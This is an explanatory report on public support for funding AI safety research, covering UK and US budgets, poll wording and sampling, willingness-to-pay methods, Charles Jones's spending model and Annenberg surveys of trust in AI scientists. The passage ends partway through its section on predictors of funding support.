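# Public support for funding AI safety research, and what drives it

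## What support for funding AI safety research means

Artificial intelligence (AI) safety research aims to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. Researchers test systems for dangerous abilities or behaviour, often before release. They also work on alignment, which aims to make systems act as people intend, and on control, which aims to limit the damage a system could do if alignment failed. Governments, AI companies and philanthropic donors fund this work.

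Public support for funding AI safety research means that ordinary people say they want a government, company or donor to spend money, or more money, on it. Researchers measure this support with surveys, but most surveys about AI cover other topics, such as how worried people are or whether they want new laws. No published study appears to have tested what raises or lowers support for funding AI safety research. The evidence therefore has to come from related questions, and its value depends on how closely those questions relate to funding this research.

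### Who pays, and how much

Britain is a convenient example of public funding because its government publishes a budget line for the work. The AI Security Institute, a research body inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), tests leading AI systems before release, advises policymakers, and looks for solutions through its own research and grants. In its October spending plan, DSIT (2025) allotted the institute £66 million for 2025/26 and £60 million a year for the next four years, a level meant to maintain current operations. The four-year total of £240 million is about 0.4% of the department's research budget for the same years. Britain has nearly 70 million people, so £60 million a year is less than £1 per person.

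In October 2026, after security incidents involving models from the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic, the government promised the institute another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) confirms the sum. The Straits Times doesn't give a period for the spending. If all of it falls within the four-year plan, the institute's total rises by half, to £360 million.

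Some funding mixes public and private money. The AI Security Institute's web page *The Alignment Project* describes a fund launched in 2025 whose backers include Canadian and Australian government bodies, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Anthropic and donors such as Schmidt Sciences. The fund reports awarding over £27 million to more than 60 projects, in grants of £50,000 to £1 million. OpenAI's share is £5.6 million, according to the UK government's February 2026 announcement, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The AI Security Institute reports more than 800 applications for the first 60 grants, so fewer than one in thirteen succeeded. These figures exclude what companies spend on their own safety staff and what other governments and donors spend outside the fund.

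A person who tells a pollster that the government should spend more on "AI safety" could easily have in mind work that falls outside the definition above. For example, the same British budget contains £100 million for a laboratory that will use AI to detect and track biological threats, and AI companies have promised the laboratory £200 million in credits for using their models, according to TechRadar's *The UK government wants to invest £100 million*. The laboratory may protect people from a danger that AI makes worse, but detecting pathogens does not make any AI system safer.

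### Five outcomes that polls can measure

In survey research, an outcome is the answer that researchers want to explain. Polls on AI can measure at least five outcomes, and a high score on one is, by itself, only weak evidence of a high score on another.

Concern is the most familiar measure of public attitudes to AI. *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance* (Dreksler, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reports that in August 2023, 52% of US adults felt more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, and 10% felt more excited than concerned. Answers depend on whether people are asked about society or their own lives. In a British poll of May 2023, 64% of adults expected automation to destroy more jobs than it created, but 14% worried about their own current job.

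Support for regulation means wanting rules on AI, and it is usually high. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025), an overview for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), cites a November 2022 poll in which 82% of Americans wanted regulation to protect consumers. Rules also have costs, but respondents seldom think of them as money they would have to pay.

Supporting AI research in general means wanting work on AI to be funded whatever its purpose. A similar attitude is support for further AI development. *Support for AI Development* (Jones, 2024) describes an automated system that measures support for further development among American adults every day. Someone who fears AI has a reason to want less AI research but more AI safety research, so a finding about support for one can suggest the opposite of what is true for the other.

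Supporting funding for AI safety research means wanting someone to spend money on making AI safer. Willingness to pay is the most a person would pay for this, directly or through taxes. Polls about AI budgets tend not to include a price, so they measure support rather than willingness to pay.

An invented respondent shows how much the five can differ. Denise is 54, drives a bus in Leeds and follows AI news closely.

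| Outcome | Question | Denise's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Concern about AI | How worried are you about AI, from 0 to 10? | 9 |
| Support for regulation | Should AI companies face stricter rules? | Yes, strongly |
| Support for AI research in general | Should the government spend more on AI research? | No |
| Support for AI safety research | Should more money go into research that makes AI safer? | Yes, if the companies pay |
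| Willingness to pay | What is the most extra tax you would pay each year for that research? | £0 |

Her answers are consistent, because she thinks the firms selling the technology should pay to make it safe and doubts that the government would spend her money well. Her neighbour might rate his worry at 3 and still be willing to pay £20 a year, much as he pays for house insurance. The five outcomes therefore don't form a scale on which a pollster could infer the higher ones from the lower.

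In a study of 24 OECD countries, summarised by Dreksler and colleagues, Busemeyer and Tober found that people who worried about automation were more supportive of compensation for workers, but not of social investment such as education and retraining. Like education and retraining, AI safety research takes time to produce benefits, so worry about AI may not increase support for funding it either, though this is a guess based on research about jobs.

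### What researchers have asked so far

The AI Survey Hub for Attitudes and Research Exchange (AI SHARE) is a database of survey questions about AI. The Governance and Responsible AI Lab at Purdue University built it with partners at other American universities. It holds 1,872 questions from 218 studies, all in English and dating from 2014 to 2023. The GovAI overview uses the 189 studies on public opinion to describe how researchers study it. Dreksler and colleagues based the overview's account of what the public thinks on a separate review, which they call non-systematic, of literature mostly from the United States and Britain.

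It is unknown how many of the AI SHARE questions concern money for safety, because Dreksler and colleagues sort the questions by kind of attitude, concept and application, and none of these categories isolates spending. They report that 88% of the questions are about what people know or judge, 4% about what they feel and 7% about what they do. Willingness to pay is close to behaviour, which researchers have studied little in public opinion on AI.

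Three results in the overview's chapter on regulation and governance come near the subject:

- In November 2022, 70% of Americans agreed that "industry should invest more in AI assurance measures to protect the public". Assurance here means checks that a system is safe and works as claimed.
- In July 2023, 72% of Americans backed a commitment by AI companies to invest in cybersecurity for their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained system and that a thief could copy.
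- In October 2023, 62% of British adults and 52% of American adults supported an international, government-backed institute to test whether powerful AI is safe.

Companies would pay for the measures in the assurance and cybersecurity questions. The institute would presumably need public money, but the question, as the overview reports it, mentions no amount or tax. Denise could say yes to all three without being asked to support a specific amount of public spending.

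### From answers to percentages

Pollsters question perhaps a thousand people to learn about millions, so it matters how they recruit them. In a probability sample, every member of the population has a known, nonzero chance of selection. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a June and July 2026 survey of 1,320 US adults from a panel recruited this way. In an opt-in sample, people volunteer, often by joining a website that pays for answers. Probability samples are costly and rare in this field. Of 112 AI SHARE studies, 18% used them, 39% used online samples with some correction to resemble the population, and 43% used uncorrected online samples. Bogus answers can also inflate measured support in opt-in panels. Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, found that 4% to 7% of opt-in respondents give bogus answers, which lean towards the positive.

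Pollsters usually correct an unrepresentative sample by weighting the responses. Suppose that graduates make up 60% of a sample but 35% of the population, and that 70% of graduates and 50% of other people support a larger budget for AI safety research. The unweighted result is 62%. If the pollster counts each graduate as 35/60, or about 0.58 of a person, and everyone else as 65/40, or about 1.63, the result falls to 57%. This corrects only the imbalance in education. If people who like technology are more likely to join online panels at every level of education, the weighted figure will still be wrong.

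Even a perfect random sample differs from the population by chance. The margin of error describes how much. For a share *p* in a sample of *n* people, at the customary 95% confidence level, it is

margin = 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

With *p* at one half and *n* at 1,000, the margin is 3.1 percentage points. If pollsters drew many such samples and put this margin around each result, about 95% of the ranges would contain the true figure. For Annenberg's 1,320 respondents, the margin is 2.7 points before adjusting for weighting, which normally widens it. For a subgroup of 200, it is 6.9 points. By the end of May 2026, Jones had 8,551 respondents for 766 daily estimates, or about eleven new people per estimate. A sample of eleven would have a margin of about 30 points, so the tracker is useful for following changes over months but not for measuring opinion on a single day. The formula does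 not account for errors caused by a biased sample or a leading question.

Few people have a settled view on research budgets, so it matters whether a poll offers a "don't know" option. Only 11% of the questions in AI SHARE do. Without that option, people tend to make up an opinion on the spot. In 2022, the polling firm Ipsos found that 12% of respondents claimed to know at least a fair amount about a politician Ipsos had invented. If 40% of the public favoured a bigger safety budget, 20% opposed it and 40% had no idea, a poll with a "don't know" option would report 40% support. Removing the option would raise reported support to 60% if the undecided split evenly, and excluding the undecided from the count would raise it to 67%.

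Agreement bias, the tendency to say yes to whatever is proposed, also inflates measured support. The 70% who wanted industry to invest more in assurance were agreeing with a statement, so the true figure may be lower. The evidence on regulation is less vulnerable to this bias. In a global survey in October 2022, 71% disagreed with the statement that AI regulation is not needed, while 17% agreed. Agreement bias would have reduced that majority. The overview's governance chapter has no comparable reversed question about safety funding, such as "the government already spends enough on making AI safe".

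### Predictors and drivers

A predictor of support is a variable that correlates with it, while a driver is a variable that would change support if it changed. Suppose people who trust scientists are more likely to back AI safety research. Trust is then a predictor, but it is a driver only if raising a person's trust would raise their support. Schooling might instead produce both, in which case a campaign to build trust would not change support. In the study of automation and jobs, Dreksler and colleagues write that worry "increased" support for compensation, but a survey of attitudes in a single year, 2020, shows by itself only that the two are correlated.

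Random assignment avoids this problem. If a computer picks half of 2,000 respondents at random to read a short news report about an AI accident, the two halves will differ only by chance in schooling, trust, politics and everything else, including things nobody thought to measure. Suppose 58% of those who read the report and 52% of the rest then support more money for AI safety research. The 6-point difference has a margin of error of about 4.4 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation and the report probably caused most of the difference. The result applies only to that report and to answers people gave minutes after reading it. Evidence will always be weaker for possible drivers that researchers cannot assign at random, such as long-standing trust in government.

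Random assignment can also measure how a poll question's wording affects the answers. In July 2023, 57% of US voters preferred government regulation of AI and 18% preferred self-regulation by industry, in answer to a question that first gave one argument for each. Dreksler and colleagues warn that the arguments may have affected the result, but readers can't tell from the published percentages how much. If the pollsters had shown the arguments to a random half of the voters and asked the other half the question without them, the difference between the two groups' answers would have measured the effect.

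## Polls about money for AI safety, and the price they leave out

The AI Policy Institute, an American think tank, has come closer than most pollsters to asking about money for AI safety research. In January 2025 it polled 1,228 people through online panels for Transformer, a publication about AI policy. Transformer's *Americans overwhelmingly support AI safety mandates, new poll finds* led with the finding that 73% of respondents wanted mandatory safety measures for AI companies, and omitted the question closest to funding. The AI Policy Institute's *AIPI Toplines* lists all the questions and percentages.

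That question concerned the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that develops measurement and technology standards. NIST also housed the US AI Safety Institute, which evaluated AI systems and wrote voluntary safety standards for the companies building them. The pollsters told respondents that NIST was "strapped for federal funding", described a proposed foundation that could collect money from companies and philanthropists to support the agency's work, and asked whether they supported creating it. Of the respondents, 43% supported the proposal, 18% opposed it and 39% were unsure.

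It is hard to know what the 43% wanted. The question states as fact that the agency is "strapped for federal funding," gives no argument against the foundation, and proposes a remedy that costs taxpayers nothing. People could say yes because they want more safety testing, want to spare taxpayers, or think an agency short of money sounds deserving. People who say no because the government should pay for its own agency, or because AI companies shouldn't finance the body that tests their products, might still want more public money for safety. The toplines contain no version of the question without "strapped for federal funding," so the phrase's effect on the result is unknown.

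### Authorising an institute and funding it

The same poll asked whether Congress should authorise the US AI Safety Institute, which means writing it into law so that it would survive a change of administration. Congress normally sets budgets in separate laws, so authorising the institute would not itself fund it. Another question described a bill that would authorise the institute and create prize competitions, shared datasets and testing facilities at government laboratories.

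In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute asked 1,007 likely voters about authorising the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the successor to the US AI Safety Institute. This time the question included an argument from each side (*AI Toplines*, 2026).

| Proposal | For | Against | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation to support NIST, January 2025 | 43% | 18% | 39% |
| Authorise the US AI Safety Institute, January 2025 | 56% | 12% | 32% |
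| Bill to authorise it and add facilities, prizes and data, January 2025 | 47% | 16% | 38% |
| Authorise CAISI, June 2026 | 64% | 17% | 20% |

The bill may have been less popular than authorisation alone because it included facilities and prizes, which cost money. But unlike the bill question, the authorisation question included a long, favourable description of the institute's mission. Either difference could explain the 9-point gap.

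Support for authorisation was 8 points higher in 2026 than in 2025, but opposition was higher too because fewer people were unsure. Among people with an opinion, support was 82% in 2025 and 79% in 2026. The difference was larger among Republicans, whose support was 48% in 2025 and 66% in 2026. The two polls are not comparable enough to show a trend in opinion. By 2026 the office no longer had "safety" in its name, the question emphasised cyberattacks and bioweapons, and the poll covered only likely voters.

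Daniel Colson founded the AI Policy Institute, a think tank, to advocate oversight of AI that would reduce catastrophic risks, according to the institute's press release *New Poll*. Time calls it a nonprofit that advocates caution. Even so, there is some evidence that its polls are sound. In 2023 it paid YouGov, a large polling firm, to repeat some of its questions, and the institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that the results were close. The close match supports the quality of its panels, but it is not evidence about the wording, because both pollsters used the same words.

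The think tank's margins of error are also wider than the standard formula gives for its sample sizes. For 1,007 people the formula gives 3.1 points, but the stated margin is 4.2, equivalent to a simple random sample of about 540. Weighting probably accounts for the difference. The wider margin hardly affects a result such as 64% to 17%, but it matters for small differences between questions or parties.

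### The missing price

None of these questions includes a dollar amount, although the amounts are public. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) wrote in a letter about the coming year's budget that Congress had given NIST $1.85 billion, including $55 million for AI research and measurement. Of that $55 million, $10 million was for CAISI. AI therefore made up about 3% of the budget of NIST, the agency that the proposed foundation would support.

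CAISI's $10 million comes to about 3 cents for each of roughly 340 million Americans. Britain's AI Security Institute, with £66 million for 2025/26, costs about 95p per person. The comparison somewhat supports the claim that NIST was short of money, at least for this work. A supporter of a Senate bill said in a statement published by Senator Todd Young's office that the British institute had ten times CAISI's funding. At $1.30 to the pound, the British budget for 2025/26 is 8.6 times as large.

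A House draft of June 2026 would give CAISI $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*. A pollster could describe this as $100 million of taxpayers' money, as ten times the current budget or as 29 cents per person, and these descriptions would probably get different levels of support. Leaving out the price avoids this problem, but then some respondents will guess the cost and others will not think about it at all.

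Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, did name a sum, but for AI research and development, not safety specifically. In June 2024 it asked 1,225 likely voters about spending nearly $32 billion of taxpayers' money, or about $94 per American. The proposal was for annual spending. Fairclough's *A Strong Majority of Voters Believe Congress Shouldn't Fund AI Innovation* reports that three in five were opposed, including 54% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans.

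The survey then told voters that advocates wanted Congress to require safety guidelines before funding AI research, and 73% said Congress should withhold the money until it had passed such laws. Next, voters read about AI companies lobbying members of Congress and answered the original $32 billion question again. Opposition rose by 8 points overall, with increases of 10 points among independents, 7 among Republicans and 5 among Democrats.

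The 8-point drop is weak evidence that information about lobbying reduces support. Every respondent read that information, so there was no comparison group. By the time they were asked again, voters had also considered the case for safety guidelines, and some may have felt that the pollster expected them to change their answer. Even if the information about lobbying caused the drop, the poll measured support for funding AI research in general, not AI safety research.

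Georgia CEO's *National Survey Shows Americans Want Congress to Invest More in Science* (2026) describes a survey that named no price, in which nearly seven in ten Americans wanted Congress to invest more taxpayer dollars in science and technology. The survey was done for Research!America, a group that campaigns for medical research. The missing price may explain the gap between that majority and the 2024 opposition, but science in general is also more popular than AI. No pollster here asked about the same research with and without a sum, so the effect of the price can't be separated from the effect of the subject.

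### A share of someone else's budget

Just Capital, a nonprofit that surveys Americans about corporate behaviour, polled 2,052 US adults, 98 people from an investors' conference and 111 senior executives for *American Public, Investor, and Executive Perspectives on Responsible AI Deployment* (2025). It asked what percentage of a company's total AI investment should go to AI safety. The public and the investors favoured more than 5%, while executives were more likely to say they planned to spend between 1% and 5%.

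The public and executives gave different answers partly because they were asked different questions. Members of the public said what companies should spend, and executives said what their own companies planned to spend. An executive might well think that companies in general should spend 8% but expect her own to spend 3%. The samples of executives and investors are also too small for fine comparisons. Even a random sample of 111 executives would have a margin of error of about 9 points, and people who attend an investors' conference are not a random sample of investors.

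"AI safety" was also broad enough to cover work outside this report's definition. As an example of the rise in safety spending, a technology manager at a medical device company told Just Capital about securing the design documents used to train AI. That protects the company's secrets but doesn't make AI systems safer.

Respondents were also allocating companies' money, not their own, and they didn't have to choose between causes. In the same survey, the public wanted companies to put more than 10% of their AI budgets towards workers who lose their jobs to AI. In April 2026, according to Just Capital's *Mid-Year 2026 American Public, Investor, and Corporate Leader Perspectives on Responsible AI* (2026), 58% of the public wanted more than 5% for those workers, compared with 17% of corporate leaders. If a pollster asked about six causes this way, the preferred shares could add up to most of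 a company's AI budget. The answers show that people want companies to pay for safety, but asking them to divide a fixed budget would show how much they want it compared with other things.

### How the format changes the answer

The simplest poll question describes a proposal and asks whether people support it. When the AI Policy Institute asked this about mandatory cybersecurity standards for AI companies in January 2025, 68% were in favour and 9% against. The next question gave both sides' arguments and asked which side people agreed with more, and 64% sided with supporters and 15% with opponents. The arguments may have changed some people's minds, but the shift was small, perhaps partly because respondents had just committed themselves to an answer.

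The June 2026 poll shows a bigger gap between formats, though the questions covered different subjects. Three agree-or-disagree statements, including one calling for a guaranteed "off switch" for the most powerful systems, won 82% to 86% agreement. Eight proposals presented with arguments on both sides won 55% to 71% support. Agreement bias would raise the first figures, and the opposing arguments would lower the second. One of the three statements also asserted that there is a serious risk of losing control of AI before saying that Congress should address it, which left no good answer for people who doubted the risk but wanted Congress to look into it.

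A poll that presents arguments on both sides is more useful for predicting what happens when a proposal meets opposition. The Program for Public Consultation (2025) went further, with a questionnaire of about 20 minutes that gave background as well as arguments for and against each AI policy. However, people who have just spent 20 minutes on AI policy no longer resemble the general public. The pollster also chooses the arguments. In the CAISI question, opponents warned of bureaucracy and government influence over the industry, but neither side's arguments mentioned the cost.

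When a poll makes people choose between two options, the result depends heavily on the alternative. In June 2026, 78% chose required safety measures and 8% chose no regulation. When the alternative was a temporary ban on more powerful systems, 66% chose the safety measures and 21% chose the ban. The effect is clearest for data centres, where 57% chose a ban on new local ones over data centres with no AI rules, but 38% chose it over data centres with safeguards.

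The AI Policy Institute's report describes its forced choices as pairing each option with its strongest objection, but the printed wording of the three questions about safety measures, bans and no regulation gives descriptions of the options and no objections. The "no regulation" option is also easy to reject, since it leaves all responsibility for illegal activity with users. An equivalent question about funding would offer a choice between more safety research and none. More safety research would probably win easily, and a finance minister would learn very little from the result. Respondents would find it harder to choose between safety research and more nurses.

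One of those questions does involve research. The temporary ban would last until research had shown that more powerful systems were safe, and 63% preferred it, while 17% preferred no regulation. The ban's supporters are relying on somebody to do that research, but the question doesn't mention who would pay for it.

Trade-off questions include a downside. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80% of US adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. Another 9% wanted the fastest possible development even if that meant fewer rules, and 11% were unsure. Vigers and Lall, in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, report that 88% of Democrats and 79% of Republicans wanted to keep the rules.

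Slower AI is a drawback only to people who want faster AI. In Gallup's survey, 30% of those who favoured keeping the rules trusted AI to make fair decisions, compared with 56% of those who favoured speed. Many people in the first group may have welcomed a slowdown. Falling behind a rival is probably a more serious drawback, since 79% of Gallup's respondents thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026), based on Change Research's survey of 1,741 registered voters, reports that voters still chose safety rules when the survey raised this possibility.

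Gallup's result is good evidence that people would support safety rules even if the rules slowed the country's progress in AI. It is much weaker evidence about whether they would pay for safety research, because a taxpayer would notice $50 deducted from her pay but might never know that an AI system had arrived six months late.

### Asking people for a price

Economists use contingent valuation to measure the value of things that nobody sells, such as a cleaner river. A survey describes the benefit and how people would pay for it, often through a tax, and asks whether they would pay a stated amount. Researchers randomly vary the amount between respondents to see how support falls as the price rises.

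Suppose that 70% of the public would pay £5 a year for AI safety research, 50% would pay £20, 30% would pay £50 and 10% would pay £100. To estimate the average cautiously, researchers can assume that each person would pay only the highest listed amount they would accept. Then 30% pay nothing, 20% pay £5, 20% pay £20, 20% pay £50 and 10% pay £100, for an average of £25.

The first difficulty is that respondents don't have to pay. They may say yes to £50 because they feel generous, want to please the interviewer or want to show support for the cause. Hypothetical amounts tend to be higher than real payments when researchers compare the two. Scaling the answers up to a whole population also multiplies the error. Britain has about 55 million adults, so overstating the average by £5 would add £275 million a year to the estimated benefit, more than four times the AI Security Institute's annual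 budget.

Respondents also tend to ignore the size of the benefit. In an American experiment from the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues asked separate groups what they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds from dying in oil ponds. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88. People seem to have based their answers on their concern about dying birds rather than the number of birds. A survey on AI risk could easily have the same problem, because respondents might offer the same amount for a programme that reduced the chance of catastrophe by one in a thousand as for one that reduced it by one in a hundred.

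Some people who value the benefit will say they would pay nothing because they object to how it would be funded. Denise, the bus driver who wanted AI companies to pay for safety research, would be one of them. Researchers call such answers protest zeros and often ask a follow-up question to identify them. Protest zeros could be common in surveys about AI safety research because the companies that create the risk are rich and easy to name.

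### A benchmark from the value of a life

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) calculates what it should be worth to reduce the risk that AI kills everyone, without asking anyone about AI. This is Charles Jones, a Stanford economist, not the Jones who tracks daily support for AI development. His review of related research cites no contingent valuation (a survey that asks people what they would pay) of AI risk.

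His starting point is the value that US government agencies put on saving a life when they assess safety rules, about $10 million. The figure applies to small reductions in risk. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to remove a one-in-10,000 chance of dying, they would together pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. Jones applies the same value to a 1% risk:

1% × $10 million = $100,000 per person.

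This is more than a year of US GDP per person, which is about $85,000. But people would be buying protection for the rest of their lives, so they could spread the payments. If the danger is 20 years away, spreading about 100% of a year's GDP over 20 years gives the paper's figure of about 5% a year. Without rounding, the payment is $5,000 a year, or 5.9% of $85,000. Both percentages assume that the money would remove the whole risk.

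Jones then builds a model in which spending removes only part of the risk and each extra dollar achieves less than the one before. People give up some consumption now in return for a better chance of being alive later. The best level of spending is the point at which another dollar of consumption is worth exactly as much as the extra safety it could buy. In Jones's slides of August 2025, a simple approximation shows how the parts fit together:

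*s* ≈ *φ* × *δ* × *v* − 1/(*ξ* × *T*)

Here *s* is the best share of GDP to spend each year, *δ* is the risk without any spending, and *φ* is the share of that risk that money could ever remove. The value of a person's remaining life, in years of consumption, is *v*. The number of years until the danger arrives is *T*, and *ξ* is the share of the removable risk that spending a full year's GDP would eliminate.

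Jones sets *v* at 120. A 40-year-old with 40 years left has a life worth $10 million, so after ten years the remaining 30 are worth $7.5 million. Dividing by average consumption of $56,000 gives 134 years, and discounting the future by 1% a year reduces this to about 120. With *φ* at one half, *δ* at 1%, *ξ* at one half and *T* at ten years, the calculation is

0.5 × 1% × 120 − 1/(0.5 × 10) = 0.60 − 0.20 = 0.40.

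The first term means that people would give up 60% of a year's GDP to eliminate the removable risk. The second is subtracted because spending is only partly effective. The result is 40% of GDP every year for ten years, which Jones points out is too high. The approximation leaves out how much more painful further cuts become once people have given up a large part of their consumption, and it understates how quickly the returns to safety spending fall. The full model gives 15.8%. With a risk of 0.5%, the first term falls to 0.30 and the approximation gives 10%, much closer to the full model's 8.3%.

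The model's answer changes a good deal with its inputs. In each row below, Jones changes one assumption and leaves the others alone.

| Assumption | Baseline | Changed to | Best spending, share of GDP a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| All baseline values | – | – | 15.8% |
| Risk without spending (*δ*) | 1% | 2% | 23.2% |
| Share of risk that money can remove (*φ*) | 50% | 20% | 5.9% |
| Removable risk eliminated by a year's GDP (*ξ*) | 50% | 20% | 7.2% |
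| Value of a life | $10 million | $5 million | 8.3% |
| Years until the danger (*T*) | 10 | 20 | 10.2% |
| Value placed on future people | None | As many people as are alive now | 29.5% |

Jones also ran the model 10 million times with inputs drawn at random from wide ranges. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65% of the runs and zero in 33%. His slides end with a lower figure that he considers easy to justify, a third of 1% of GDP, or $100 billion a year. That is about $300 per American, or 10,000 times CAISI's $10 million budget.

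### Objections to the inputs

Jones's baseline risk of 1% is a judgement. It is well below the median estimate in a survey he cites of more than 2,500 AI researchers, which was 5% or 10% depending on the question. But there is no record of past AI catastrophes to check these estimates against. If the true risk is 0.1%, the first term of the approximation falls to 0.06, below the 0.20 deduction, and the best amount to spend is zero.

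Agencies mostly apply the official value of a life to risks far smaller than 1%. Someone might pay $1,000 to avoid a one-in-10,000 risk but not have $100,000 to avoid a risk a hundred times larger. The $100,000 is therefore better understood as the value of the protection than as a prediction of what people would agree to pay. Even spread over 20 years, the cost would be $5,000 a year, a heavy burden for most households.

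Jones's earlier work also shows how much the acceptable risk from AI depends on assumptions about the value of extra income. In a 2024 paper, which he summarises in the slides, he asked what risk of extinction people should accept in return for AI that raised economic growth to 10% a year. Under one common assumption about how much extra income adds to well-being, the answer was 33%. If extra income matters less to people who are already rich, the answer fell to 2% or below, but rose to 25% if AI also halved death rates. The newer paper takes AI development as given and fixes the assumption about income, so its ranges leave out some of this disagreement.

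The effectiveness of spending has the least evidence behind it. No experiment has shown how much of the risk spending a year's GDP would remove. Jones covers this uncertainty by trying values of *ξ* from zero to 99%, but he assumes that every value in that range is equally likely. His "mitigation" is also broader than safety research. In the slides, he suggests slowing AI development and concentrating on narrow uses such as medicine, and either could cost a great deal without funding any safety researchers.

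Effectiveness matters for public opinion too. If spending removes a fifth as much of the risk as Jones assumes, the deduction in the approximation becomes 1/(0.1 × 10), or 1.00, which exceeds the 0.60 that people would give up to be safe, so the best spending is zero. A taxpayer could value her life at $10 million, put the risk at 1% and still reasonably refuse to pay because she expects the research to fail. The polls on NIST, CAISI and corporate safety budgets had no question about whether people thought the work would succeed.

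## The Annenberg surveys: views of scientists and federal funding of AI research

Taxpayers' opinions of researchers probably partly determine whether they expect the research to succeed. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania asks Americans what they think of scientists and whether the federal government should fund their work. In 2024 and 2025, it also asked about AI scientists and AI research. The results are probably the closest published evidence on what predicts support for funding AI safety research, but they concern funding for AI research in general.

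### Five perceptions of scientists

The questionnaire has 13 items, which the researchers group into five perceptions. The wording comes from the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Factors Assessing Science's Self-Presentation (FASS) survey questions*.

| Perception | Number of items | Content of the items |
|---|---|---|
| Credible | 3 | Scientists are competent, are trustworthy and share my values |
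| Prudent | 3 | Scientists feel superior to others; they cut corners to get grants and publish; science creates unintended consequences |
| Unbiased | 2 | Scientists give the public unbiased conclusions; they overcome their human and political biases |
| Self-correcting | 3 | How often peer review catches mistakes, scientists take responsibility for them, and the scientific community acts to prevent further fraud |
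| Beneficial | 2 | Findings of the past decade have benefited the country; they have benefited people like me |

Each item is scored from 1 to 5, and a higher score is more favourable to scientists. The three prudence items are all criticisms, so agreeing with them lowers the score. They also cover rather different faults, since a modest and honest scientist could still invent something with terrible side effects.

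### Conservatives, liberals and science funding

The centre's researchers first used the five perceptions to predict support for funding science as a whole. In *Factors Assessing Science's Self-Presentation model*, Ophir, Walter and colleagues (2023) analysed a 2022 probability sample of 1,154 US adults. The perceptions explained 40.6% of the variance in support for increasing federal science funding and 33.7% in support for federal funding of basic research, which seeks knowledge for its own sake.

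Variance explained measures how much the predictors improve a researcher's guesses about people's answers. Suppose the answers to a funding question run from 1 to 5, and the researcher guesses the average for everybody. Squaring each error and averaging the squares gives the variance, say 1.5. If guesses based on the five perceptions reduce the average squared error to 0.9, the variance explained is

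1 − 0.9/1.5 = 40%.

A figure of 0% would mean the perceptions were useless for guessing, and 100% would mean every guess was right. The figure doesn't show how many people support funding or whether their perceptions cause their support.

Conservatives who thought scientists failed to overcome their biases were less likely to support either kind of funding. Among liberals this perception made no difference, the researchers told Dolan (2023), in *When do liberals and conservatives support science funding*. Two further differences appeared only for basic research:

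- Liberals and conservatives who saw little benefit in science gave similar answers about funding it. Among people who saw a lot of benefit, liberals were more supportive.
- Liberals who thought scientists imprudent were more supportive than conservatives who thought the same. The difference disappeared among people who thought scientists very prudent.

In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Five Factors That Assess Well-Being of Science Predict Support*, Ophir says that perceptions of bias and imprudence drive conservatives' reluctance to fund research. A single survey can't establish that causal claim. Conservatives who already dislike federal spending might come to see scientists as biased because scientists rely on federal grants. The researchers acknowledged to Dolan that a controlled experiment would be the real test of their model.

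### How Americans rate AI scientists

*Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* (Walter, Ophir and colleagues, 2025) applied the same 13 items to AI. The respondents came from a national probability panel that the centre surveys repeatedly. Panellists answered questions about climate scientists in November 2023, and about AI scientists and scientists in general in February 2024 and February 2025. Each wave had between 1,538 and 1,716 respondents.

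The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *ASK Trust in Science Surveys 2023* (2024) reports the percentages for the first round of AI questions. Only half of the panel, 779 people, rated AI scientists on the 13 items in that round. Weighting widens the margin of error for that half to about 4.8 points, which is still small compared with most of the gaps below.

| Share who agreed | Scientists in general | Climate scientists | AI scientists |
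|---|---|---|---|
| They are competent | 70% | 62% | 49% |
| They are trustworthy | 59% | 54% | 28% |
| They share my values | 36% | 38% | 15% |
| Their science creates unintended consequences | 37% | 40% | 59% |
| They cut corners to get grants and publish | 40% | 33% | 43% |
| They overcome human and political biases | 42% | 35% | 21% |
| Their findings have benefited people like me | 60% | 44% | 35% |

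The whole February 2024 panel also rated how much they trusted various groups to act in the best interest of people like them. Only 12% trusted AI scientists a lot or a great deal, compared with 36% for scientists in general and 17% for religious leaders. The figure for business leaders was 5%. Another 34% trusted AI scientists a moderate amount. Most of the public trusted them a little or not at all, but only 24% had no trust in them.

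The ratings barely changed in the following year. The 13 published scores for February 2025 average 2.97 for AI scientists and 3.30 for scientists in general. The average for climate scientists in 2023 was 3.26. AI scientists scored lowest on unintended consequences in both years, at 2.26 and then 2.33.

The figures from Walter and colleagues support a weaker claim than their conclusion that unintended consequences drive the gap between AI scientists and the other two groups. In 2025, AI scientists scored lower than scientists in general by 0.52 points on unintended consequences, 0.59 on trustworthiness, 0.54 on personal benefit and 0.52 on shared values. Unintended consequences made up about an eighth of the total gap across the 13 items. In the comparison with climate scientists, unintended consequences had the largest gap, 0.66 points, but the gaps on trustworthiness and shared values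 were almost as large.

The belief that AI research had benefited "people like me" did increase, from an average of 3.15 to 3.34. The small figures printed beside the averages appear to be standard errors, and if they are, the increase is too large to be due to chance alone. This matters for funding because perceived benefit was the strongest predictor of support.

### What predicted support for funding AI research

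Walter and colleagues used the five perceptions and political ideology to predict support for federal funding in each field. The table gives standardised coefficients, which put all the predictors on the same scale by measuring them in standard deviations (a standard deviation is a typical distance from the average). For example, the 0.31 for benefit in 2025 means that people one standard deviation higher on perceived benefit were 0.31 standard deviations more supportive of funding AI research than people who matched them on everything else in the model.

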